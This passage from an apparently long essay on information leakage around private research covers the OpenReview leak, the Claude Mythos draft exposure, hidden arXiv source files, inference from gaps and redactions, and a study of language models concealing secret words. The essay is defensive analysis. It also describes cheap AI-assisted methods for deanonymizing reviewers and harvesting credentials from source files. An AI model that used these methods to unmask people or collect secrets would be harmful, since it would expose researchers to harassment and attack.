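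Precision also depends on how often the target is in the pool. Suppose a system runs 1,000 searches, each for a different target. It correctly identifies half of the targets who are in the pool, and names the wrong person in 2 per cent of all searches. If all 1,000 targets are in the pool, it makes 500 correct identifications and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 96 per cent. If only 100 are, it makes 50 correct identifications and the same 20 wrong ones, and precision falls to 71 per cent. The tests by Bauersfeld and colleagues and by Gloire and Mitra always included the real author, so a match is less reliable than in those tests when the real author may not be on the list.

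### Reviewers and the OpenReview leak

Reviewers, like authors, know what a private paper contains. The reviewers of Urbina and Ekins's paper on toxic molecules saw details that the published version left out. Journals and conferences usually keep reviewers anonymous, but many publish the reviews.

*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) tested whether a review could be used to find the reviewer's own paper. Large conferences often require people who submit papers to review other people's, so a person's review and paper may be public at the same time. Wang and Luo took signed reviews from journals and removed the signatures. For each of 298 reviews, their program searched a median of 414 papers from the same broad field and period. It compared the review's content with each paper's title and abstract, and the review's content and style with the replies that the paper's authors wrote to their own reviewers.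 A language model then reordered the twenty best matches.

The program ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6 per cent of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 and 5.3 per cent for a random ranking. Running it on all 298 reviews cost $2.74. With a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, it ranked the reviewer's paper first for 56.4 per cent of reviews, and the cost rose to $143. Once the reviewer's paper appears under its authors' names, the reviewer must be one of them.

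Disguising the writing style helped only partly. When an AI model heavily paraphrased the reviews, the program still ranked the right paper first 20.5 per cent of the time. The paraphrasing removed more than half of the information in the style but almost none in the content. For example, a reviewer who objects that an experiment lacks a particular statistical correction reveals an interest in that correction, even if the objection is reworded.

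Results might be weaker at a real conference, since it may have thousands of papers rather than a few hundred. In Wang and Luo's test, the reviewer had also personally written the reply that the program used for comparison, whereas conference authors usually reply as a team.

In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, a website that manages peer review for many AI conferences, exposed the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs (who recommend which papers to accept), so nobody had to infer them. According to ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour after the organisers heard of it on 27 November. By then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45 per cent of the total, and was circulating them. The next day the organisers found that one person had posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers.

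Outsiders harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers also learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and of reports that people had known about the flaw since 11 November. They restored every review to its state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair. In a later retrospective, ICLR reported that the flaw had existed for three weeks and that the relationship between reviews and acceptances was similar to previous years. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* makes clear that other conferences had the same problem.

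### The harm to named people and the case for naming them

The ICLR leak shows how readily strangers will pressure people once they have a list of names. Those strangers apparently wanted to influence decisions about papers, and nobody has reported that they sought secret research. But someone who wants a withheld method can use the same approaches, as Gidney and the experts in the RAND study warned.

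An attacker can also target a researcher's computer. In January 2021, Google reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had befriended security researchers online, offered to work with them on software flaws and sent them files containing malware. Those researchers were easy to find because they discussed their work publicly. Lermen and colleagues warn that deanonymization would let hostile groups identify important employees in the same way and build rapport with them.

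Wrongly identifying someone as an anonymous author can hurt a person who has no sensitive information. Even a fairly accurate search might name the wrong person one time in ten. If someone then demands the information, the person named cannot provide it and may have trouble proving that they don't have it.

But researchers need credit. A virologist who spends eighteen months on a paper they can't publicly claim has little to show their next employer, and the loss is worst for people early in their careers. Names also help readers judge the work. The engineer on the refusals paper works for the company whose model the group tested, and readers who don't know this can't allow for the conflict of interest. Outsiders with urgent questions about a weakness also need someone to contact, as Tor's developers did in 2014.

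Hiding the names is easiest to justify when the authors are hard to guess and would be worth approaching. In a field of a thousand people, leaving four names off a paper could protect them from anyone without the time or money to search. If the field has only twelve people, a determined rival could approach them all, so the authors would lose credit for very little protection. Anonymity is also least reliable for the people who need it most, because the few who can do an unusual kind of work tend to have distinctive records.

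Accountability doesn't always require public names. ICLR banned members of its community who had threatened or colluded with others, and rejected their papers. It could do this because the organisers knew who they were. A funder or research institute could likewise keep a confidential list of authors and their conflicts of interest. But a single flaw may expose everyone on the list, as it did at OpenReview.

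A system can limit this damage by storing names separately from papers. In January 2026, an attacker broke into a different review system and downloaded about 500 papers, but the attack did not expose the authors' or reviewers' identities, according to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026). After the OpenReview leak, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, doubled its donation to the site to pay for more staff, better security audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

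## Project registries and publishing systems

Funders and research teams publish lists of work in progress, so a project can become public before there is a paper about it. A registry entry usually shows the funder, who is doing the work, the subject, the dates and the amount of funding. It can show where someone expects to find something, even though it contains no findings.

Suppose the funder of the invented refusals project lists its grant as £450,000 over eighteen months. If a researcher costs about £100,000 a year, the grant pays for three full-time researchers, so a rival can tell the effort is substantial. The end date also suggests when to expect results.

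Later changes to an entry are harder to interpret. If the funder adds a year and another £300,000, the group may have found something worth pursuing, or someone may have been ill. Suppose one project in five makes an important finding, and the funder extends 45 per cent of those projects and 30 per cent of the rest. News of an extension then raises the probability of an important finding only from 20 to about 27 per cent. A change of wording can reveal more. If "safeguard persistence after model updates" becomes "AI reliability", anyone who saved the old entry can infer that somebody thought it said too much. (Entries that vanish altogether belong with the other kinds of gap in the next section.)

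### How funders list AI safety grants

Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety research that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, lists each grant's recipient, purpose, amount and date in an online database. The entries include $5,555,550 in 2016 for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $30 million in 2017 for general support of OpenAI. Entries like these reveal little about any experiment, because the money supports an organisation rather than a project.

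Public research councils usually publish more about a project's subject. The US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation put each project's title, lead researcher, institution, dates and value online, with a summary of the planned work. A call for proposals can reveal research subjects even earlier. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published the research questions for its Alignment Project before it had chosen whom to fund, so readers could later match names to those subjects.

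Some registries make exceptions for sensitive work. The law behind USAspending.gov does not require agencies to disclose classified information, but most AI safety research isn't classified. In 2021, EA Funds, whose Long-Term Future Fund supports many individual AI safety researchers, began letting recipients choose whether their grants are publicly reported. The Open Science Framework lets researchers who register a study plan in advance keep it private for up to four years.

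These rules determine whether an entry is public, but the funder and the researchers choose its wording. For the refusals project, the wording matters more than whether the entry is public. The funder could list the recipient, the amount and "research on AI safeguards" without helping a rival much, but the phrase "after model updates" would hint at when the safeguards fail.

### Project Zero's early notices

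The best real-world test of a deliberately uninformative entry comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies. The team reports each flaw privately and gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details. Since 29 July 2025, under a policy it calls Reporting Transparency, it has also publicly listed each new report within about a week of sending it. Each entry gives the company or project that received the report, the affected product, the report date and the deadline.

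Willis, who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' software. For example, a chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, but users stay exposed until the phone maker adds the fix to its own update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". With a public entry, the phone maker at least knows there is something to ask about.

Willis said the entries would not help attackers, because they include no technical details and nothing that Project Zero thinks would materially help anyone find the flaw. Project Zero (2019) had similarly argued in its FAQ that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker gains almost nothing from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server.

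This is convincing for a single entry, which doesn't describe the flaw. But CyberGym-E2E showed that AI agents can now often find flaws without a description, so an attacker who can search only a few products might reasonably use the list to choose which ones.

The entries also reveal more together than separately. Of the 39 distinct entries in Project Zero's table for 2025, 17 concern Samsung's image decoders, an Adobe toolkit for a photo format, or a library for another image format. Only the full table shows that the team was concentrating on image software. The rule on classification by compilation requires this kind of additional association. Revealing this focus probably did little harm, because attackers already knew that phones process pictures from strangers, and the makers had fixed all 17 flaws by March 2026.

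A change in an entry's status may help an attacker more than the original entry. On 10 August 2026 the team reported five flaws in Oracle's VirtualBox, and the table dates all five fixes to 15 September. Anyone comparing the program before and after the update would have known to look for at least five security changes. Knowing this saves a capable attacker little time, however. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that attackers using language models can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

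On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's table for the year had 107 entries. Of these, 57 were closed, with a median time of 42 days. Another 44 were open and within their deadlines, and six were overdue.

The trial seems to have no published evaluation. Silvanovich's post announces a new disclosure policy but gives no results from the trial. Nobody seems to have traced an attack to an entry, but this is weak evidence that the entries are harmless, because an attack would look the same whether or not the attacker had used the table.

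The tables allow a rough check on whether the entries make companies work faster. About two thirds of the 2025 reports closed within 90 days, as did four fifths of the 2026 reports that were old enough to have reached their deadline. In the decade before the trial, makers fixed about 85 per cent within 90 days. The mix of products changes from year to year, so these figures don't show that the trial slowed anyone down, but they show no sign of a large improvement either. There is even less evidence on Willis's main aim of getting fixes onto users' devices sooner. The first date on which a user's device was known to be protected is missing for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

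The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the extra pressure the policy puts on companies but feared that entries with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. Adding the severity, however, would show attackers which entries were worth their time.

Schneier also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. Google's share has since fallen to 14 of the 107 entries for 2026, compared with 44 for Apple. Project Zero still reports when its employer misses a deadline, and five of the six overdue entries are Google's.

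The entries will soon be useful to attackers for a shorter time. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* used to give users 30 days to install a fix before the team published the details. The new policy drops this delay, and the team publishes details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The period is 90 days now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Silvanovich says the team is shortening it because AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

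Project Zero's argument that its entries are harmless depends on readers already expecting flaws in products with many parts. The argument would apply less well to an entry that named a company, its biology safeguards and a deadline, because those safeguards are a much smaller target than an operating system.

### The Claude Mythos exposure

Publishing systems can reveal far more than registries because they often hold the text itself. In March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog publicly accessible. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the company's content management system, which stores its website's pages and images, made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The files were not visible on the website, but the system sent them to anyone who knew how to request them.

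One of the files was a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft as calling it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The draft also described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Another file had details of a private retreat for the heads of European companies.

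Anthropic closed off the files after *Fortune* magazine contacted it on 26 March. It confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers, and that the model was a "step change" and its most capable so far. It blamed human error for the exposure and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or its core infrastructure. The confirmation added information, because a draft may be out of date or exaggerated.

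The draft stated the model's name, abilities and release plan, so the exposure is not an example of the mosaic effect, in which a reader has to combine separate pieces of information. A few details were closer to metadata. The draft's headings and publication date suggested that the company was preparing a launch, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's "parental leave", which reveals something private even to people who never open the image. Nolan also describes a purer case of metadata leakage from 2018, when the names of new iPhones appeared in a public list of the pages on Apple's website hours before their launch.

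Mythos would not have stayed secret for long, since test results for a preview version were public in April. A safety team that kept a report on an unfixed weakness in a similar system could lose much more. Such files are also becoming easier to find. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can write scripts to search a whole collection for file-name patterns a person might miss.

### Hidden content in arXiv source files

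Researchers can make a similar mistake when they upload a paper to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers shared before peer review). arXiv asks authors who use the typesetting language LaTeX to submit their source files, and it publishes these files with the paper. They often contain comments that do not appear in the finished paper, and sometimes old drafts or data that nobody removed. The problem became widely known in 2023 through a paper on GPT-4, whose source files contained material about the model's toxicity that the authors had left out of the finished version.

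In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) searched a random sample of 100,000 submissions. They used pattern matching to look for items with a recognisable form, such as web links and access keys, and a language model, Qwen-2.5 72B, to read the comments. The model flagged 9,926 papers, or 9.9 per cent. Most of the flagged material was personal information, peer reviews or disputes between co-authors, but it included 47 sets of login details. The researchers also found nearly 650 links to private files on services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and about two thirds of the linked content opened without a password. Some links led to unpublished manuscripts, unreleased data sets or the weights of AI models.

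They checked all the login details by hand but only about a tenth of the personal information, reviews and disputes, so the 9.9 per cent probably includes some false alarms. Downloading the files and running the language model cost about $90, and they estimate that doing the same for the whole archive would cost around $3,300, so an attacker could repeat the search cheaply.

*Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with source files up to the end of 2025. To exclude standard templates, the study counted a hidden item as distinctive only if it appeared in no more than two submissions. It found distinctive comments in 75 per cent of submissions, distinctive metadata in 56 per cent, and distinctive files that the finished paper did not use in 25 per cent. At least one of these appeared in 88 per cent of submissions.

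The 88 per cent is not comparable with the 9.9 per cent, because even a deleted sentence counts as hidden. A language model flagged 7.0 per cent of the distinctive comments as sensitive. After checking a sample by hand, Pennekamp and colleagues estimate that at least 3.6 per cent really were. They also confirmed 265 access tokens, 171 passwords and at least 200 online documents that held sensitive content and were open to anyone with the link.

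These tokens, passwords and a few private keys came from at most 8 in every 100,000 submissions, compared with 47 sets of login details per 100,000 in the smaller study. A likely reason for the difference is that Pennekamp and colleagues searched by pattern, while Qwen could recognise a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence.

Someone trying to reconstruct a private project might learn more from mundane items such as bibliography files and file dates. Pennekamp and colleagues found that 93 per cent of bibliography files listed works that the finished paper did not cite, and that 8.4 per cent of submissions reused the bibliography from an earlier one unchanged. If the invented refusals group published a harmless companion paper with the same bibliography file, it would also publish the private paper's forty references. File dates could give a rough idea of when the work began, since in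 83 per cent of submissions they went back more than 180 days before the upload.

Security researchers' papers contained more hidden material than other computer science papers. Dubniczky and colleagues found that papers from large companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, were overrepresented among those whose source files had no comments, which suggests that some companies routinely clean their files.

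Dubniczky and colleagues recommend an automatic tool, such as Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner, which arXiv also endorses. Pennekamp and colleagues tested that tool and five others, found that none passed all nine of their tests, and wrote their own, ALC-NG. The table compares ALC-NG with three of the older tools on the 2.32 million papers that Pennekamp and colleagues could rebuild from source.

| Tool | Tests passed, out of nine | Papers from which it removed hidden content | Papers it failed on or visibly changed |
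|---|---|---|---|
| One-line script endorsed by arXiv | 1 | 95% | 4.2% |
| Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner | 5 | 91% | 19% |
| arXiv Cleaner | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| ALC-NG | 9 | 98% | 15% |

The third column counts papers from which a tool removed anything, so the one-line script scores well even though it handles only the simplest comments. Google's tool left thousands of comments in place, including seven links to shared drafts. None of the older tools removed metadata such as where a photograph was taken. ALC-NG does, but it scored perfectly partly because its makers designed the tests. It also failed on or altered about one paper in seven, so authors still need to check the finished document.

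Authors have to clean their source files before the first upload, because arXiv keeps old versions public. Pennekamp and colleagues wrote to 2,660 authors about serious leaks, and seven of those who replied had uploaded a cleaned version without realising that the original files were still available. Only 41 per cent of the 112 authors who completed a survey had known that arXiv publishes source files and what that implies. Authors can change a leaked password or restrict access to an open document, but they have no such remedy for a comment that describes an unfixed weakness.

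There is little sign that anyone is collecting this material on a large scale. In May 2025, Pennekamp and colleagues hid web links in the source files of a harmless paper. They recorded visits to the links in the finished paper, but none to those that appeared only in the source files. However, the test covered only one paper and would not have detected anyone who read the comments without following the links.

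## Gaps, redactions and refusals to comment

A reader can also learn from a missing record if they had reason to expect it. Suppose a research group has published a report on AI safeguards every spring for five years, and this spring it publishes nothing. Someone who follows the group will wonder whether it has found something it can't publish.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far that suspicion should go:

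probability of a secret finding, given the gap = (s × p) / (s × p + i × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the reader gave to a secret finding beforehand, s is the chance of a gap if there is one, and i is the chance of a gap if there isn't. Suppose p is 10 per cent and s is 80 per cent. The answer then depends on how common innocent gaps are:

| Chance of an innocent gap (i) | Probability of a secret finding after the gap |
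|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% |

The reader learns nothing in the last row's case, because the report was equally likely to be missing either way. Illness, late funding and job changes cause innocent gaps, so a group that is often late has some protection without trying.

A record that disappears is usually more suspicious than one that never existed. Suppose a funder removes 1 in 1,000 ordinary grants from its website each year, but 1 in 10 of those that have become sensitive. A reader who thought a particular grant had a 1 per cent chance of being sensitive should raise that estimate to about 50 per cent when its entry disappears. If the funder had just rebuilt its website and lost a tenth of all its entries, the reader would learn almost nothing from the disappearance. When the government withdrew a weapons report from the Los Alamos library in the *Progressive*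 case, no wider loss of records disguised the removal.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelt Flerov) inferred from the absence of scientific papers that the United States had a secret weapons programme. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. After the German invasion he served as an air force lieutenant but still followed uranium research when he could, according to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Foreign journals had regularly carried articles on the subject before the war, and when he found that they had stopped, he concluded that the work had become a military secret.

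He wrote to leading physicists and officials, who mostly ignored him, and then to Stalin. In The New York Review of Books, a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942, while Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) dates it to the middle of that year.

Flyorov was right to infer a secret American bomb programme from the gap in fission papers. Fission had been a very active subject in several countries, so one group's illness or lost funding could not explain the gap, but the war could have explained much of it. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in June 1941, when physicists moved to more urgent work. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, was protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign reader who noticed that Soviet fission papers had stopped appearing might have inferred a Soviet bomb programme that did not yet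 exist.

According to Shamberg, Flyorov noticed the same silence in German journals and drew the same conclusion about Germany. If so, he probably overestimated the German effort, which Peierls had correctly judged to be modest.

Espionage seems to have mattered more than Flyorov's letter in persuading Stalin. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on the British government's MAUD report, which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway explains that Moscow did nothing with it at first because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. But by 10 March 1942 Beria's officials had prepared a letter to Stalin summarising the British work, probably before Flyorov wrote his. Further intelligence about German research followed, and Stalin ordered a project on 28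 September.

Shamberg concludes that Flyorov's letter "did not play a decisive role", and the review of Holloway's book leaves open whether it would have made a difference by itself. But Sergei Kaftanov, the government's science representative, recalled Flyorov's letters as one of the essential factors. Kaftanov was there, but he published his memoir in 1985, when Soviet writers could hardly have credited spies.

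The missing papers may have had more effect through Soviet foreign intelligence. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran its scientific department, noticed the same silence and drew the same conclusion. According to Shamberg, he told officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out which research centres were working on uranium. Shamberg gives no date for the instruction, so it may have come after the first reports from London. Still, the episode shows how an intelligence service can use a gap as a reason to start looking rather than as a finding.

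The lack of any response from American physicists to Flyorov's 1940 discovery, which had appeared in an American journal, may also have played a part. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Kurchatov's assistant Igor Golovin as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The quotation is second-hand, and one short paper can easily go unanswered for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

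None of these gaps revealed how to build a bomb, and Soviet physicists learned more about that from a published paper. Before the war reached the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a method Peierls had published to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They arrived at about 10 kilograms of uranium, which was small enough to make a bomb practical. Holloway mentions in the Nuclear Museum interview that Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the method.

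### Neither confirm nor deny

In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop news organisations reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records. American lawyers call such a reply a Glomar response. The NSA took the same position when the plaintiffs in *Halkin* asked whether it had intercepted their messages.

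A refusal to confirm or deny protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when there is no secret. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 similar requests, and 50 of them concern something it needs to hide. If it refuses to confirm or deny only in those 50 cases, every refusal reveals a secret. If it also refuses in 150 harmless cases, a refusal means a 25 per cent chance of a secret. If it refuses every time, the chance is 5 per cent, which the requester could have worked out beforehand.

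The drawback of this consistency is that 950 people don't get an answer that would have done no harm. It is also hard to maintain, because a company that faces a false rumour about a dangerous AI model will want to deny it. If it denies three false rumours and declines to comment on the fourth, people will reasonably suspect that the fourth is true. A delay can raise the same suspicion, if the press office normally answers within an hour but takes two days to say "no comment".

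The FBI relied on the same need for consistency to justify its blanket refusal to release records of its own searches, which Judge Moss rejected. An organisation can avoid refusing so broadly by choosing a narrow class of questions to decline. An AI laboratory could, for example, decline all questions about biology tests on unreleased models and answer all others. It must define the class before it knows the answers, or the choice of class will reveal them.

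### What a redaction leaves behind

A redaction shows a reader where the missing words were and often how long they were. Suppose the invented refusals group publishes its paper with one word blacked out: "The refusals failed after the developer ▇▇▇▇▇▇▇ the model." The missing word is evidently something a developer does to a model, such as "updated", "retrained" or "compressed". The bar's length may rule out one or two of these. If the group cites public safety rather than trade secrets in a note, the reader can also infer that it is more worried about attackers than competitors.

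Such clues can be enough to recover a word. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan studied a declassified White House intelligence memo with a word blacked out before "service". They identified the typeface, measured the gap and searched a dictionary for words of the right width, which left about 1,500. The word before the gap was "an", so the missing word had to begin with a vowel sound, which left a few hundred. Context made "Egyptian" the most likely choice. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois found that several popular tools for redacting PDF files preserved the exact positions of the surrounding letters. A reader can use these positions to distinguish between names that look equally long on the page.

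Such methods work best on a single word or name from a known list. A blacked-out paragraph has too many possible wordings, but its position can still be informative. If a risk report has one redacted line in most chapters and four redacted pages in the chapter on biology, readers can tell that the biology chapter caused the most concern.

AI developers have begun to publish reports of this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic released a partly redacted pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the full text and published its own assessment. A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redacted passages undermine the conclusions, without revealing what they contain. But reviewers, like press offices, have to be consistent, because readers will notice if a reviewer vouches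 for the redactions in six reports and says nothing about those in the seventh.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about safety. According to a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact this information only as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

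An explanation can itself leak, and the statute allows for this by requiring the description only as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit. For the refusals project, a developer might write either of these notes:

- "We have removed technical details of a safeguard test to protect public safety."
- "We have removed the update procedure that disables biology refusals to protect public safety."

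Both describe what is missing and why, but the second reveals the finding. The first reveals much less, though it also gives outsiders little basis for judging whether the redaction was necessary.

An article in Lawfare had criticised earlier draft transparency bills for letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, even if this made the public version incomprehensible. The bills included no process for verifying or contesting the redactions. The duty to keep the full text at least makes a later check possible, but a developer's description of its own redaction is not independent verification. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents. It therefore does not seem to cover the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers must send to the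 state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every quarter.

### Writing around a secret

An author can write a new text that avoids a sensitive subject instead of blacking out a passage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They gave each model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to choose the one whose author had been given a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

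No story contained the secret word, but many contained its themes. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument of glowing amber wood. Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image a reader might associate with the word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Told to avoid associations, and guesser told to look for avoidance |
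|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3 | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 42.9 |

A score well below 50 per cent is as informative as one well above it. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway, so the guesser chose the other story as the better match. Someone who knew to reverse the guesser's choices would have been right 75 per cent of the time for Opus and 91 per cent for GPT-5.4.

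But that person would have to know that the model was avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences, it did better than chance for only two of the six models. Avoidance also made the word much harder to name without a candidate. With up to twenty guesses, the guesser named the word in 45 of 210 trials when the models only had to keep it secret, and in 2 of 210 when they avoided all associations. So avoidance hid the word well from a reader who had no idea what it was, but badly from one who had already narrowed it to two possibilities.

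Sonnet's stories show how a reader can infer a secret from what is missing. When Sonnet had to avoid its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew Sonnet's habit and the list of 15 words could raise the probability that this story's secret was "lighthouse" from 7 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. Holtzman and West slightly overstate the leak when they suggest that a reader of several stories could identify the secret by elimination, because three or four other stories had no lighthouse either.

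Short jokes did not reveal the word, because the models tended to tell the same ones regardless. Opus told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told every time it had no secret. The atom joke therefore suggested that Opus had a secret but not what it was, much like a refusal to comment that an agency uses only when it has something to hide. (The instructions with and without a secret also differed in wording, which may have affected the choice of joke.)

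The experiment used single words and mostly fiction, so it provides little direct evidence about technical writing. When the models wrote five-paragraph essays on a topic of their choice, only Llama's essays leaked, and an abstract gives an author even less freedom. The risk would be greatest if researchers gave a model their private paper and asked it for a loosely defined public text, such as a blog post about the group's interests.

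### When laboratories publish less

Leading AI laboratories reveal less about how they build their models than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

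An outsider might suspect that the laboratories are hiding dangerous capabilities. But there are several rival explanations, and each would leave somewhat different traces:

| Explanation | What else an outsider might expect to see |
|---|---|
| Protecting methods from competitors | Fewer details about training, but continued papers on safety tests |
| Fear of lawsuits | Silence about training data in particular |
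| Researchers moving to product work | Their names on product announcements instead of papers |
| A change of format | Fewer papers, but more blog posts and longer reports on each model |
| An embargo on an unfixed weakness | A gap on one narrow subject that ends after a fix |
| A dangerous capability | A gap on one narrow subject that continues, perhaps with new hires in that field |
| Disappointing results | A subject that the laboratory drops and its researchers leave |

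Competition alone would make most laboratories publish less, so a general decline in publication is very weak evidence of a hidden danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory has a dangerous capability it has not disclosed. If the laboratory would publish less in 90 per cent of cases with such a capability and 80 per cent without one, the decline raises the probability only to 22 per cent.

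A gap in publications on one subject is stronger evidence of withheld work than a general decline, particularly if the same researchers are still at the laboratory and publishing on other subjects. Flyorov based his inference on the absence of papers about uranium, not just a wartime shortage of physics papers. A rival laboratory can interpret such a gap better than most readers because it may have obtained the same result and know which paper to expect.

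## Ways to limit leakage and what they cost

A research group that hides every trace of a private project leaves a gap for rivals to interpret, while one that publishes all the usual records leaves clues. It can usually do better by checking the records together before they appear and changing only those that matter. Al Ameen built software that does roughly this for companies and individuals. A similar procedure would suit a private paper:

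1. List every public record of the project, including those that other people control (such as the funder's page) and those that will appear later (such as a conference programme).
2. State the secret as a set of questions that a hostile reader would want to answer.
3. Give all the records to a reader who doesn't know the secret, and see which questions they let the reader answer.
4. Find the record that gives away most, and reword, delay or withhold it.
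5. Test again, preferably with a different reader, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The questions are sensitive too, because asking whether refusals fail after model updates suggests that they do. Al Ameen's program runs on an ordinary laptop because checking how much such questions or other private material reveal by sending them to a company's AI model would disclose them to the company.

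Choosing what to change is harder when a reader can reach the same answer by several routes. Suppose a reader can identify the company in the refusals project from the author list alone, or from a grant page and some slides together. Al Ameen's planner looks for a hitting set, which is a group of records to change that includes at least one from every route. Here the set would have to include the author list and either the grant page or the slides.

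### The procedure applied to the refusals project

Suppose none of the project's records is public yet, the company will have a fix in thirty days, and a rival can test one candidate weakness a day. The rival can think of five companies, twenty events that might precede the failure and ten techniques, or 1,000 candidates in all. The rival can identify the company from the engineer's name and the event from the phrase "after model updates" on the grant page. The nine references on one technique raise its probability from 10 to about 36 per cent, so the rival tests that technique first.

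| What the group changes | Candidates left | Chance that the rival succeeds within thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100% |
| Chooses a plainer title | 10 | 100% |
| Withholds the references | 10 | 100% |
| Withholds the engineer's name | 50 | 71% |
| Rewords the grant as "research on AI safeguards" | 200 | 39% |
| Rewords the grant and withholds the references | 200 | 15% |
| Rewords the grant and withholds the engineer's name | 1,000 | 11% |
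| Makes all three of these changes | 1,000 | 3% |

The grant page reveals the most, so the group changes it first. While the page is still specific, withholding the references achieves nothing, because the rival can test all ten remaining candidates in ten days anyway. Once the page is vague, withholding the references cuts the rival's chance of success from 39 to 15 per cent. The group therefore has to test again after every change.

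Withholding the engineer's name would work slightly better, but it would also hide a conflict of interest. The group might reasonably accept 15 per cent and keep the name. But if the rival could test ten candidates a day, rewording the grant and withholding the references would not help, because the rival could test all 200 candidates in twenty days.

A real group won't know these numbers, but it can give the records to a colleague or a locally run AI model and ask for the most likely weakness, with the evidence for each answer.

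### Changing the wording and timing of records

A plainer title hides the finding, and a less specific but still true statement hides a detail such as the event that precedes the failure. Al Ameen's rewording test showed that this can work, but both measures fail if the precise version remains in another record. They also make the work harder for honest readers to find. For example, a researcher who searches for "model updates" will miss a grant for "research on AI safeguards".

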